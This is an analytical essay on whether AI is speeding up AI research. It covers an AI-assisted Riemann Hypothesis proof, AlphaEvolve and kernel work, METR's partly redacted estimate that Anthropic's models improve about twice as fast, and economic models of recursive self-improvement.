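Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that the methods behind the proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his comparison with a private company that announces a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That isn't weapons-grade, but the same production line might be able to enrich uranium further.

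Yudkowsky also says that people had named the Riemann Hypothesis, more than any other result, as an early warning of dangerously advanced AI. Because they named it in advance, this answers the objection to earlier AI proofs that AI might be solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it. But they could have been right that the problem was hard and wrong about what else an AI that solved it could do.

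Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, makes the broader claim that models will be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, in a post described in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. He thinks the proof exceeds the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field, so a lack of raw intelligence can't be what holds AI back elsewhere. He accepts that other fields also require context and know-how. That leaves much of the question about AI research open, because knowing which results from small models to trust is largely know-how.

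### The forecasts that the proof overtook

Few forecasters expected a proof in 2026. Tao said 35 days before the announcement that the problem needed "something beyond current AI" and suggested 2050. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date was still in the 2040s in July and around 2035 a week before the proof. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Claude put the chance of a Riemann proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%.

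Some of these misses are worse than others. The superforecasters may have been reasonable, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their predictions up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. Tao's estimate is harder to excuse, because he knows the mathematics and has worked with AI systems.

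We can conclude that experts also underestimate AI's ability to do AI research only if the mistake they made about mathematics applies there too. They may expect AI in general to improve more slowly than it does. METR's surprise at the pace of Anthropic's models, in the same month, fits that explanation. Or they may have misjudged mathematics in particular, perhaps because they didn't appreciate how much it helps that proofs can be checked quickly and with certainty. Forecasters can also overcorrect. After the announcement, a prediction market's odds that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

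### How AI research differs from a proof

Those who doubt that skill at proofs carries over to AI research argue that mathematics suits AI unusually well. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Some AI research tasks resemble proofs, such as speeding up a kernel, a small program that performs one calculation on a chip (unrelated to the kernel in Lean). Others don't, such as choosing which change to pretraining a lab should scale up.

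| | Proving a stated theorem | Making a kernel faster | Choosing a pretraining change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A fixed statement | The same output in less time | A better large model, by measures that someone has to choose |
| Check | Lean accepts or rejects the proof | Compare the output with a trusted version and time it | Train small models and judge whether the gain will last at full size |
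| Cost of a check | Usually small | Often seconds on one chip | Hours or days on many chips, and far more at full size |
| Role of chance | None | Small, and repeated timing reduces it | Identical training runs end with slightly different scores |
| Partial success | A proved lemma stays proved | A 5% gain is still useful | A gain in a small model may disappear in a large one |

Pretraining research takes many runs because results vary by chance. Suppose a change reduces a small model's prediction error by 0.2% on average, but the error also varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.2%. With n runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.2 × √(2/n), so it takes eight runs of each version before the gain is twice the standard error. Even with that many runs, if an agent tests 200 useless changes, about five will appear to reduce the error by at least 0.2%.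 In contrast, unless its checker has a bug, Lean rejects every false proof, no matter how many an agent submits.

A lab can still test whether a new model is better, as Yudkowsky could reply, but each test requires a training run, and a lab can do very few at full size. His argument works only if AI research can be tested with few resources.

A better reply is that proofs also involve choices that nobody can check. Lean can confirm a lemma in seconds, but it can't show whether the lemma will help prove the theorem. An AI system has to judge which approaches deserve more work. Alpöge supplied a good part of that judgment in the Riemann proof. The mathematician Steven Strogatz described him and Claude as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

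OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is better evidence of AI's own judgment, because the company doesn't credit its staff with any of the mathematical ideas. But about 10,000 agents worked on it at once, and most of them could have chosen badly without preventing success, since Lean can identify a correct proof among any number of failed ones. The same approach wouldn't work for full-size training runs, because no lab could do 10,000 of them and keep the best.

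### Training on proofs

Practice at proofs might improve a model's research ability, even if a proof is poor evidence of that ability. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same problem many times and a checker scores each attempt 1 or 0. Training then adjusts the model according to how far each score is from the average. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. A positive weight makes the steps in that attempt more likely. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

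A lab therefore needs a large supply of problems that the model solves sometimes but not always. Mathematics can provide such problems at almost any level of difficulty. It is much harder to get them from choosing pretraining changes, because 16 attempts at a problem would require at least 16 training runs, and the scores would be noisy.

A lab can also turn verified proofs into ordinary training data. Agents search for proofs, Lean discards the false ones, and the next model learns to imitate the rest. How much people can write no longer limits the supply, since Alpöge's 17 million lines are likely more than all the Lean code humans have ever written. But Lean checks only correctness, so clumsy proofs pass too, and a model trained on them may learn to write more.

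There is little public evidence that either kind of training improves research ability. Huxiu describes an experiment called Self-Rewriting, in which a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights. Its score on unseen mathematical problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, with improvements in eight successive rounds. Smaller models either didn't improve or got worse. The training and the test were both in mathematics, so the gain doesn't show that a model would carry the skill into another kind of work.

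AIDE², another experiment in Huxiu's survey, bears more directly on whether skill carries over. A research agent repeatedly rewrote its own code, tested the new version on AI research tasks and kept the changes that did well on a hidden evaluation. In eight days it found seven improvements to its search strategy, memory and handling of context. On four benchmarks that it hadn't used during the process, in areas as different as machine-learning engineering and weather prediction, the improved agent matched or beat one that human engineers had tuned. Its skill did carry over to new tasks, but those tasks had scores, as the original ones did.

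A lab may be able to train some kinds of judgment if it can wait to see their consequences. In Experience-Handoff RL, also in the survey, one part of the system decides which lessons from a task to write down, and training rewards it according to how well later attempts go with those notes. A lab could in principle reward choices of experiment the same way, though it would have to pay for the experiments.

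### AlphaEvolve and its successors

AI systems can also improve AI by searching for better algorithms, and here the evidence is much stronger. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, needs a starting program and an automatic way to score new versions. According to The Decoder's *AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's new AI system that autonomously creates better algorithms*, a fast Gemini model proposes many changes to the program and a stronger one analyses them in more depth. The system then scores the results and uses the best versions as material for the next round.

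AlphaEvolve worked on tiling for Gemini's training. Large matrices don't fit into a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel that multiplies them has to cut them into blocks, or tiles. Small blocks cause extra trips to slower memory, and blocks that are too large don't fit. The best size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that picks the size. Its only information about the hardware was how long each version took to run (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026).

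The new rule produced the 1% cut in Gemini's training time. Twelve more cuts of that size would reduce it by about another 11%. The system also recovered 0.7% of computing power through better scheduling in Google's data centres, and made a version of FlashAttention, another important kernel, up to 32.5% faster in benchmarks.

AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. This supports Yudkowsky's claim about testable tasks, because one method worked for both mathematics and chips. An earlier Google system, AlphaTensor, was a specialised network that used reinforcement learning to find ways to multiply matrices. AlphaEvolve relied on a general language model instead, so people could apply it to a new problem by writing a new scoring program, though they still had to choose the problem.

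Google now uses AlphaEvolve routinely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system proposed a counterintuitive circuit design that went into the next generation of Google's AI chips. The system also took two days, instead of months of human effort, to find better rules for deciding what a computer should keep in its fast memory. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's gain is much larger than Gemini's 1%, perhaps because Klarna's training program had been less optimised.

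Others have built similar systems. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes one at Meta that made kernels 1.5 to 2 times as fast on real workloads and cut their development from weeks to hours. *Waypoint* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to find quick rules for choosing tile sizes on ordinary processors. The search began from six programs built around different ideas, such as the ratio of the matrices' dimensions or the size of the processor's fast memory. It scored new rules against tile sizes that a slower, exhaustive method had already found, so here too the target was set before the search began.

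### Claude's work on AMD chips

Anthropic gave a larger example of kernel work on 10 November in a video for investors. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, said Claude Mythos Preview got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with "basically no human intervention", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*. Much AI software depends on Nvidia's programming platform, so moving a model to another company's chips means adapting or rewriting its kernels. Claude ported or wrote almost all of them. Anthropic estimates the job would once have taken 6 to 12 months.

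According to a footnote in the video, the three days covered only prompt processing, the step in which a model reads its input before it replies, for one model on one type of AMD chip "at a useful level of performance". Anthropic hasn't said whether Claude also handled the step that produces the reply, or how the speed compares with Nvidia's chips. The 6 to 12 months is an estimate from past projects, which may have covered more. The true speedup could therefore be much lower than the 60 to 120 times that the figures imply.

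Both companies gain from the story, since Anthropic was about to sell shares and AMD had committed to invest up to $5 billion in it (AMD, 2026). In its prospectus, Anthropic claims only that it can bring in new chips "in a fraction of the time it once took". But the broad claim is plausible, because other evidence supports it. In August 2025, AMD's own kernel-writing agent got 19 of 30 test kernels right, and they ran on average at 0.92 times the speed of the experts' versions. By July 2026, an AMD executive was saying that some AI-written kernels beat the most carefully hand-tuned ones.

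The AMD work could matter more for the pace of AI than a faster kernel usually does. A lab that can quickly adapt its models to any company's chips can buy more compute, one of the main resources that proponents of the bottleneck view expect to run short. Being able to adapt won't remove the shortage entirely. Agents need chips to test their kernels on, and AMD didn't have enough for its own developers, according to a finding by the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in Tom's Hardware. Anthropic expects its first chips from AMD's next generation in the first half of 2027, which will show whether Claude can repeat the result.

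### Software with a proof of correctness

Skill at proofs applies most directly to formally verified software. A person writes a specification in Lean, and an agent writes a program and a proof that the program meets it. If Lean accepts the proof, nobody has to search the program for mistakes that the specification rules out. This could ease the bottleneck in code review, since people would read a short specification instead of a long program.

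Google tried this with programs for quantum computers. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026), researchers specified what each program should do and left blanks for the program, its resource use and the proofs. Teams of agents filled in the blanks, using Lean's error messages to correct their attempts and recording solutions and dead ends in a shared wiki. For most tasks, resource use meant the number of error-protected qubits multiplied by the number of operations of a resource-intensive type. The agents' programs used between 2.49 and 290 times fewer resources than the versions they started from, according to Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026). The team didn't run them on quantum hardware.

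This method suits some kinds of AI software better than others. A specification can require a fast kernel to give the same answer as a slow, trusted one, within a margin for rounding. The fast kernel's speed still has to be measured on a real chip, whereas Lean could verify the quantum programs' costs because they were simple counts. For a pretraining change, Lean could verify that the code does what the researcher intended. That would prevent some bugs, but it wouldn't help the researcher decide whether the change was worth trying.

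### A test that could decide between the cases

Directly measuring how well models choose experiments would be a better test than more famous theorems or faster kernels, which won't settle the argument because both sides expect them. A lab could give one copy of a model extra reinforcement learning on proofs, and another copy the same amount of training on something else. Both copies and a group of experienced researchers would then see small-model results for, say, 40 possible pretraining changes, and each would pick five to scale up. The lab would train a large model with each set of five.

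If the copy trained on proofs chose better experiments than the other copy over several rounds, its skill at proofs would have carried over to the part of AI research where sceptics least expect it. If it also matched the researchers, labs would have much less need of people to choose experiments. But if it improved at proofs and kernels while its choices of experiments got no better, labs could train models to be far better at mathematics without improving their ability to direct research.

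The test would be expensive, and a lab might not publish the result. A cheaper test would be to repeat the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues with the version of Claude that worked on the Riemann Hypothesis, an internal model according to IBTimes Australia. Claude Opus 4.8 failed those evaluations mainly because it made poor decisions about what to try. If the newer model failed for the same reason, that would be strong evidence that skill at proofs doesn't carry over to AI research. Success would be harder to interpret, because the newer model has presumably had a lot of training in things other than proofs.

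## Whether AI progress has sped up

If AI has sped up AI research, a lab's models should be improving faster than before. Anthropic's probably are. METR studied the company's internal data for eleven weeks and concluded on 5 November 2026 that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. But the best scores across the industry rose at roughly their earlier rate until September, and Anthropic has kept most of METR's best evidence secret.

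### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR didn't ask to use those models, so it couldn't rerun the benchmarks to check the scores.

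METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

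### Comparing two rates of progress

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. According to the passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, this means the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two.

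An invented lab shows how such a ratio works, and how it can mislead:

| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 120 | 130 |

Up to month 18, the lab gains 10 points a year. Between months 18 and 27 it gains 15 points, or 20 a year, so the rate of progress has doubled. But if an analyst starts the faster period at month 24, the gain is 10 points in three months, or 40 a year, and the same scores show a fourfold acceleration. A real analysis fits lines through many scores instead of joining two, but its result also depends on the chosen starting month when the recent period is short.

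Anthropic ran into this in April, when it analysed Claude Mythos Preview. Notes on the model's system card, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, list three possible starting points for the faster trend:

| Faster trend starts at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

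The earlier rate barely changes across the rows. The later rate more than doubles in the last row because Opus 4.6 came out only about two months before Mythos Preview, so the slope depends almost entirely on the gap between those two models. METR, which had another half-year of scores, put the break in October 2025 and found a ratio of 1.9, both close to the first two rows.

### One jump or a faster climb

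In the spring, a simpler possible explanation for the faster trend was that Mythos Preview was a single large step, after which progress would return to its old rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* pointed to leaked information that Mythos belonged to a new tier of Claude models, larger than Opus, and suggested that the extra compute behind it might explain the jump. If so, progress could slow again once compute returned to its trend.

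We can't tell from the first six scores whether the lab has returned to its old rate or kept the faster one, so we need scores from after the jump. Suppose the invented lab finishes another model in month 30. A score of 132.5 would mean the lab had gained 2.5 points in three months, which is the old rate of 10 a year. A score of 140 would mean the faster rate had continued.

The missing scores come from Anthropic's unreleased models. Three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express. Since these models have no release dates, METR could instead use the day most Anthropic employees got access to each one. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer internal models.

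These scores rule out a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but not a jump followed by faster progress. A user of the forum LessWrong redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). The difference matters for forecasts because Anthropic gains about 29 points a year on METR's trend, but the current pace is nearer 25 if the old slope was 15 and part of the rise was a jump.

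### How uncertain the 1.9 is

METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

An assumption like this can matter so much because the index converts percentages into points. Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses an S-shaped curve, a rise from 90% to 95% on a benchmark counts for 3.7 times as much capability as a rise from 50% to 55%. With a similar curve based on the normal distribution, it counts for only 2.9 times as much. Both curves are standard, and they hardly differ in the middle of the range. But METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated,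 so the newest models score near the top, where the choice of curve makes the most difference.

The problem extends beyond Anthropic's benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that public models were getting harder to measure on the abilities that matter for AI research.

The estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Their high scores would then make the benchmarks look easier than they are, and Claude would get too little credit for doing well on them. The second explanation favours the higher estimate, but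 it goes against an objection from the spring that Anthropic might be tuning its models to its own internal benchmarks. The public data don't show which company tunes more.

METR's overall judgment of "about twice as fast" therefore doesn't follow from the AECI alone. Most of the people who worked on the assessment share this view, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They started out doubtful. METR explains that a clear acceleration would be surprising because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to grow very fast to make up for both. The team changed its mind partly because of evidence it can't publish.

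All of this concerns well-specified tasks. METR says the index might overestimate the acceleration, partly because it focuses on checkable work. METR also has evidence to the contrary, since the index has at times risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Compute was the obvious alternative explanation, because more of it usually makes a model better. METR reached its conclusion after examining how much compute Anthropic had used for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, and then estimating how much compute, data and better algorithms had each contributed.

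Steady growth in compute can account for a large part of AI progress without explaining why progress sped up. Suppose Anthropic's training compute tripled every year, both before and after October 2025, and each tripling added 6 points to the AECI. Compute would then account for 6 of the 15 points gained each year before the break and 6 of the 29 gained each year after it, so all of the increase would have to come from something else. Readers who trust METR can take its finding as an answer to the suggestion that extra compute explains the Mythos jump. Others can't repeat the calculation, because Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress.

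If compute is ruled out, several other causes remain possible. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that staff now tried many more ideas, including experiments that once weren't worth a day or two of coding. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR's figure of about 80% for October 2026 is a subjective estimate that METR calls substantially uncertain.

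If Anthropic's rate of improvement rose from 15 to 29 points a year, AI would account for about 11 of the 14 added points and other factors for about 3, so without AI the models would now be improving by about 18 points a year.

The timing is harder to explain. METR believes causes other than AI probably played a large role when the trend broke in late 2025, yet it credits AI with most of the speed-up by October 2026. If the faster rate stayed constant between those dates, the other causes must have faded as AI's contribution grew. That could happen if, for instance, Anthropic adopted a better training method in 2025 and had used up most of the gains by the following summer. Alternatively, the rate may not have been constant. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen again, and thinks it may have given this evidence too little weight.

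### What outsiders can't check

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, according to ETV Bharat. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR says the company removed more than half of the most informative evidence. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could tell readers when a finding depended on removed information.

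The public version includes the AECI scores of the codenamed models, which let dprkay redraw the chart. It leaves out what METR calls key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and Anthropic's forecasts for future models. Outsiders can therefore argue about whether the scores are rising faster, but they have little means of checking what caused any acceleration.

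Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety policy, added that the material was commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but withholding the material also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of it would have helped a rival. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thought the company had made the right call.

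Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the argument, though it would have let other experts assess it. METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the AECI does, and he supports the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

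### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's public statements in 2026 were more cautious than its private ones. Its February Risk Report argued that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. In its May review, METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was inadequate. One flaw was that the report did not account for how much AI could speed up AI research before automating all of it.

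Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August Risk Report, described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk at "low", though with less confidence, and that its best task-based tests had saturated.

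METR also read the private version, where the central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures behind one of the company's leading indicators. The public report's "less than 2" is true of 1.97, but a reader could reasonably have imagined 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low.

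The company's later figures vary:

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's document | Statement on acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk Report, public version | Less than 2 times |
| August | Risk Report, private version | Just under 2 times, possibly more |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| By early November | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model doesn't meet the policy's threshold, though that is uncertain |
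| 10 November | Amended share prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by expected models |

The fall from 1.97 in August to 1.5 in September doesn't necessarily mean that progress slowed. A leading indicator can detect faster research before the resulting models exist, whereas a benchmark trend can show it only afterward. The September figure is also a lower bound ("at least 1.5"), so the true value could still be 1.97.

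On the day METR published, McCandlish promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and where it stood against its safety policy. Anthropic repeated in the Mythos 5.2 card that more would follow soon. The company then announced in a prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold. Two days later, Zinner had found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page (*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

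### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to that. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the baseline rate.

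The definition of the doubling requires more than a ratio of two slopes. Anthropic must double the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, and automation must be a plausible cause. Zinner describes two further conditions. The pace must also be twice what the company would expect without significant contributions from AI, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

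By METR's central estimates, the pace is almost exactly twice the historical rate. It seems less likely to be double the rate expected without AI. If 80% of the speed-up comes from AI, Anthropic's models would be improving by about 18 points a year without it, and the observed pace of 29 points a year is only 1.6 times that. This calculation is crude, because it assumes that the contributions add up. But it suggests that the pace could be double the historical rate without being double the rate expected without AI. With a threefold acceleration, which METR also considers possible, the pace would be at least double both rates.

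Experts who know the evidence disagree. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't. After reading METR's November report, Cotra thought Anthropic now seemed to have crossed it.

Anthropic's policy applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling, so its determination of 10 November doesn't depend on whether progress has already sped up. Anthropic based the decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, which also explains how Mythos 5.2 could fall short of the threshold one day before the company announced that it had met the threshold.

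Expectations are worth counting because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them. By November, Anthropic had admitted in its prospectus that it had once failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to examine than scores. Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it redacted its forecasts, among other things, from METR's report.

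### The rest of the industry

If AI were speeding up AI research everywhere, the industry's best score should also have started to rise faster, but it hadn't before September 2026. In Epoch AI's data to the beginning of that month, the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year, which is well short of double that rate.

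If a lab that trails the leader doubles its pace, the industry's best score rises no faster until that lab catches up. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year and a rival 14 points behind starts gaining 28. The rival needs a year to catch up, and during that year the best score still rises by 14 points. Epoch AI's index also leaves out anything the labs haven't released.

After METR's report, a blogger pointed out in a post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short notes begun two years earlier, that the industry's trend had sped up once before. The industry's rate roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, around the time labs introduced reasoning models, which they train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. That acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate doubled about a year later, as the scores of its public models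 show, so each company seems to have doubled its pace once. Nobody credited coding agents for the first doubling, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, and nostalgebraist asks why we should credit them for the second. Perhaps Anthropic learned to use large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

This objection is stronger than the one about a single jump, and the November data don't fully answer it. METR partly agrees with it, accepting that causes other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025 and that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's finding on compute is evidence against the idea that Anthropic sped up because it began to increase its total training compute faster. The finding doesn't rule out better training methods, or a shift of compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, as the cause. METR's main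 reply would be its 80% estimate, which rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

Statistics alone can't decide between these accounts, because several trend shapes often fit the same few scores. When Epoch AI tested for acceleration across the industry, it compared a straight line, a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and several curves that keep getting steeper. It chose between the straight line and the line with one break using the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Such a test can show that a trend has bent, but determining whether agents or a new training method bent it requires evidence about what happened inside the lab.

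In September, Naam interpreted the data as showing that AI had reached a higher level but wasn't improving faster. His November finding that OpenAI's agents lagged behind forecasts on real work fits this. That finding doesn't contradict METR's estimate, because the two concern different companies and different kinds of work. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at well-specified tasks while OpenAI's agents improve slowly at messy ones.

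The next few releases from OpenAI and Google should help distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI's researchers already use agents heavily, so if agents doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI's scores should speed up again. If Anthropic was only catching up on reinforcement learning, OpenAI's scores should keep rising at the rate they have followed since 2024, and Anthropic's at their new rate.

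## Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

AI progress could double in speed once and then stay at the new speed, or slow down again as the easier improvements run out. For the speed-up to sustain itself, each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough that the next one comes sooner, even though it is harder to find.

### The standard model

Economists often start from Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. In a version for AI, A is the capability of the best AI system and R is the amount of research devoted to improving it. The growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ · A^(−β).

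The exponent λ measures the returns to doing more research at once. If λ is 1, doubling the research doubles the growth. λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find. If β is 1, the same amount of research produces half as much growth each time A doubles.

If people do all the research and β is positive, a lab has to keep adding researchers and chips to maintain the same growth rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have had to do this. But if AI does the research, R can grow along with A. If R grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises with A only if λ is greater than β. This condition is usually written r > 1, where r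 = λ/β.

The table shows what happens if β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes a year.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 6.5 years | 30 years |

At r = 1.2, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that A would become infinite after about 7.7 years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case. No real quantity can become infinite, so a limit the model omits, such as the supply of chips, would have to slow the growth.

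At r = 0.7, progress keeps slowing even though AI does all the research. In this model, an intelligence explosion happens only if r is above 1, whereas the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design even better machines would "unquestionably" lead to one.

It would be hard to tell early on which case we are in. The second doubling takes about 10 months at r = 1.2 and 15 months at r = 0.7, and benchmark scores are noisy enough to hide much of that difference.

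### Estimates of r

When A grows at a steady rate, R^λ and A^β must be growing equally fast, because otherwise A's growth rate would change. So r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R, and researchers can estimate both rates from past data.

Cunningham and colleagues measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a lab needs only half as much training compute for the same result. They use a 2024 estimate that it triples every year. The number of staff at frontier labs and the stock of AI chips have also been roughly tripling each year. That puts r at 1, on the boundary.

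They also list other estimates of algorithmic progress. If research inputs still triple every year, these imply very different values of r:

| What the estimate covers | Gain in efficiency per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 |
| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5 times | 0.83 |
| Pretraining, the 2024 estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| The whole training process, a 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.14 |
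| The whole training process, a 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The range of estimates is wide because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers usually infer it by taking the total improvement in models and subtracting the part that extra compute explains. Labs have revealed little about their training compute since 2024, so researchers have to estimate it, and any error produces an equally large error in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

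The estimates of research inputs have problems too. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and labs don't publish how they divide spending among salaries, experiments and running agents. Inputs may also be growing faster than before. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If R is growing faster and algorithmic progress isn't, r is lower than the table suggests.

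The method also assumes steady growth, which a strong feedback loop would disrupt. An estimate of r from past data could therefore be accurate for the years before coding agents but not for the years after.

### Compute as a limit

The condition r > 1 assumes that research grows in proportion to AI's capability. It won't if thousands of capable agents have to wait for the same chips. Experiments already use most of a lab's research compute. By one estimate, they took about 90% at OpenAI in 2024, and the final training runs of released models took the rest.

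Suppose research R depends on compute C and labour L according to R = 1/(0.5/C + 0.5/L), with both inputs starting at 1. In this formula, compute and labour are hard to substitute for each other. With compute fixed, ten times the labour raises R to only 1.8, a hundred times raises it to 1.98, and no amount of labour raises it above 2. Under the formula Kwa used, with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, ten times the labour raises R to about 3.5, and R has no ceiling.

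If the first formula is right, a lab with a fixed number of chips can't sustain an acceleration, however high r is. Better AI raises L, but increases in L eventually stop raising R.

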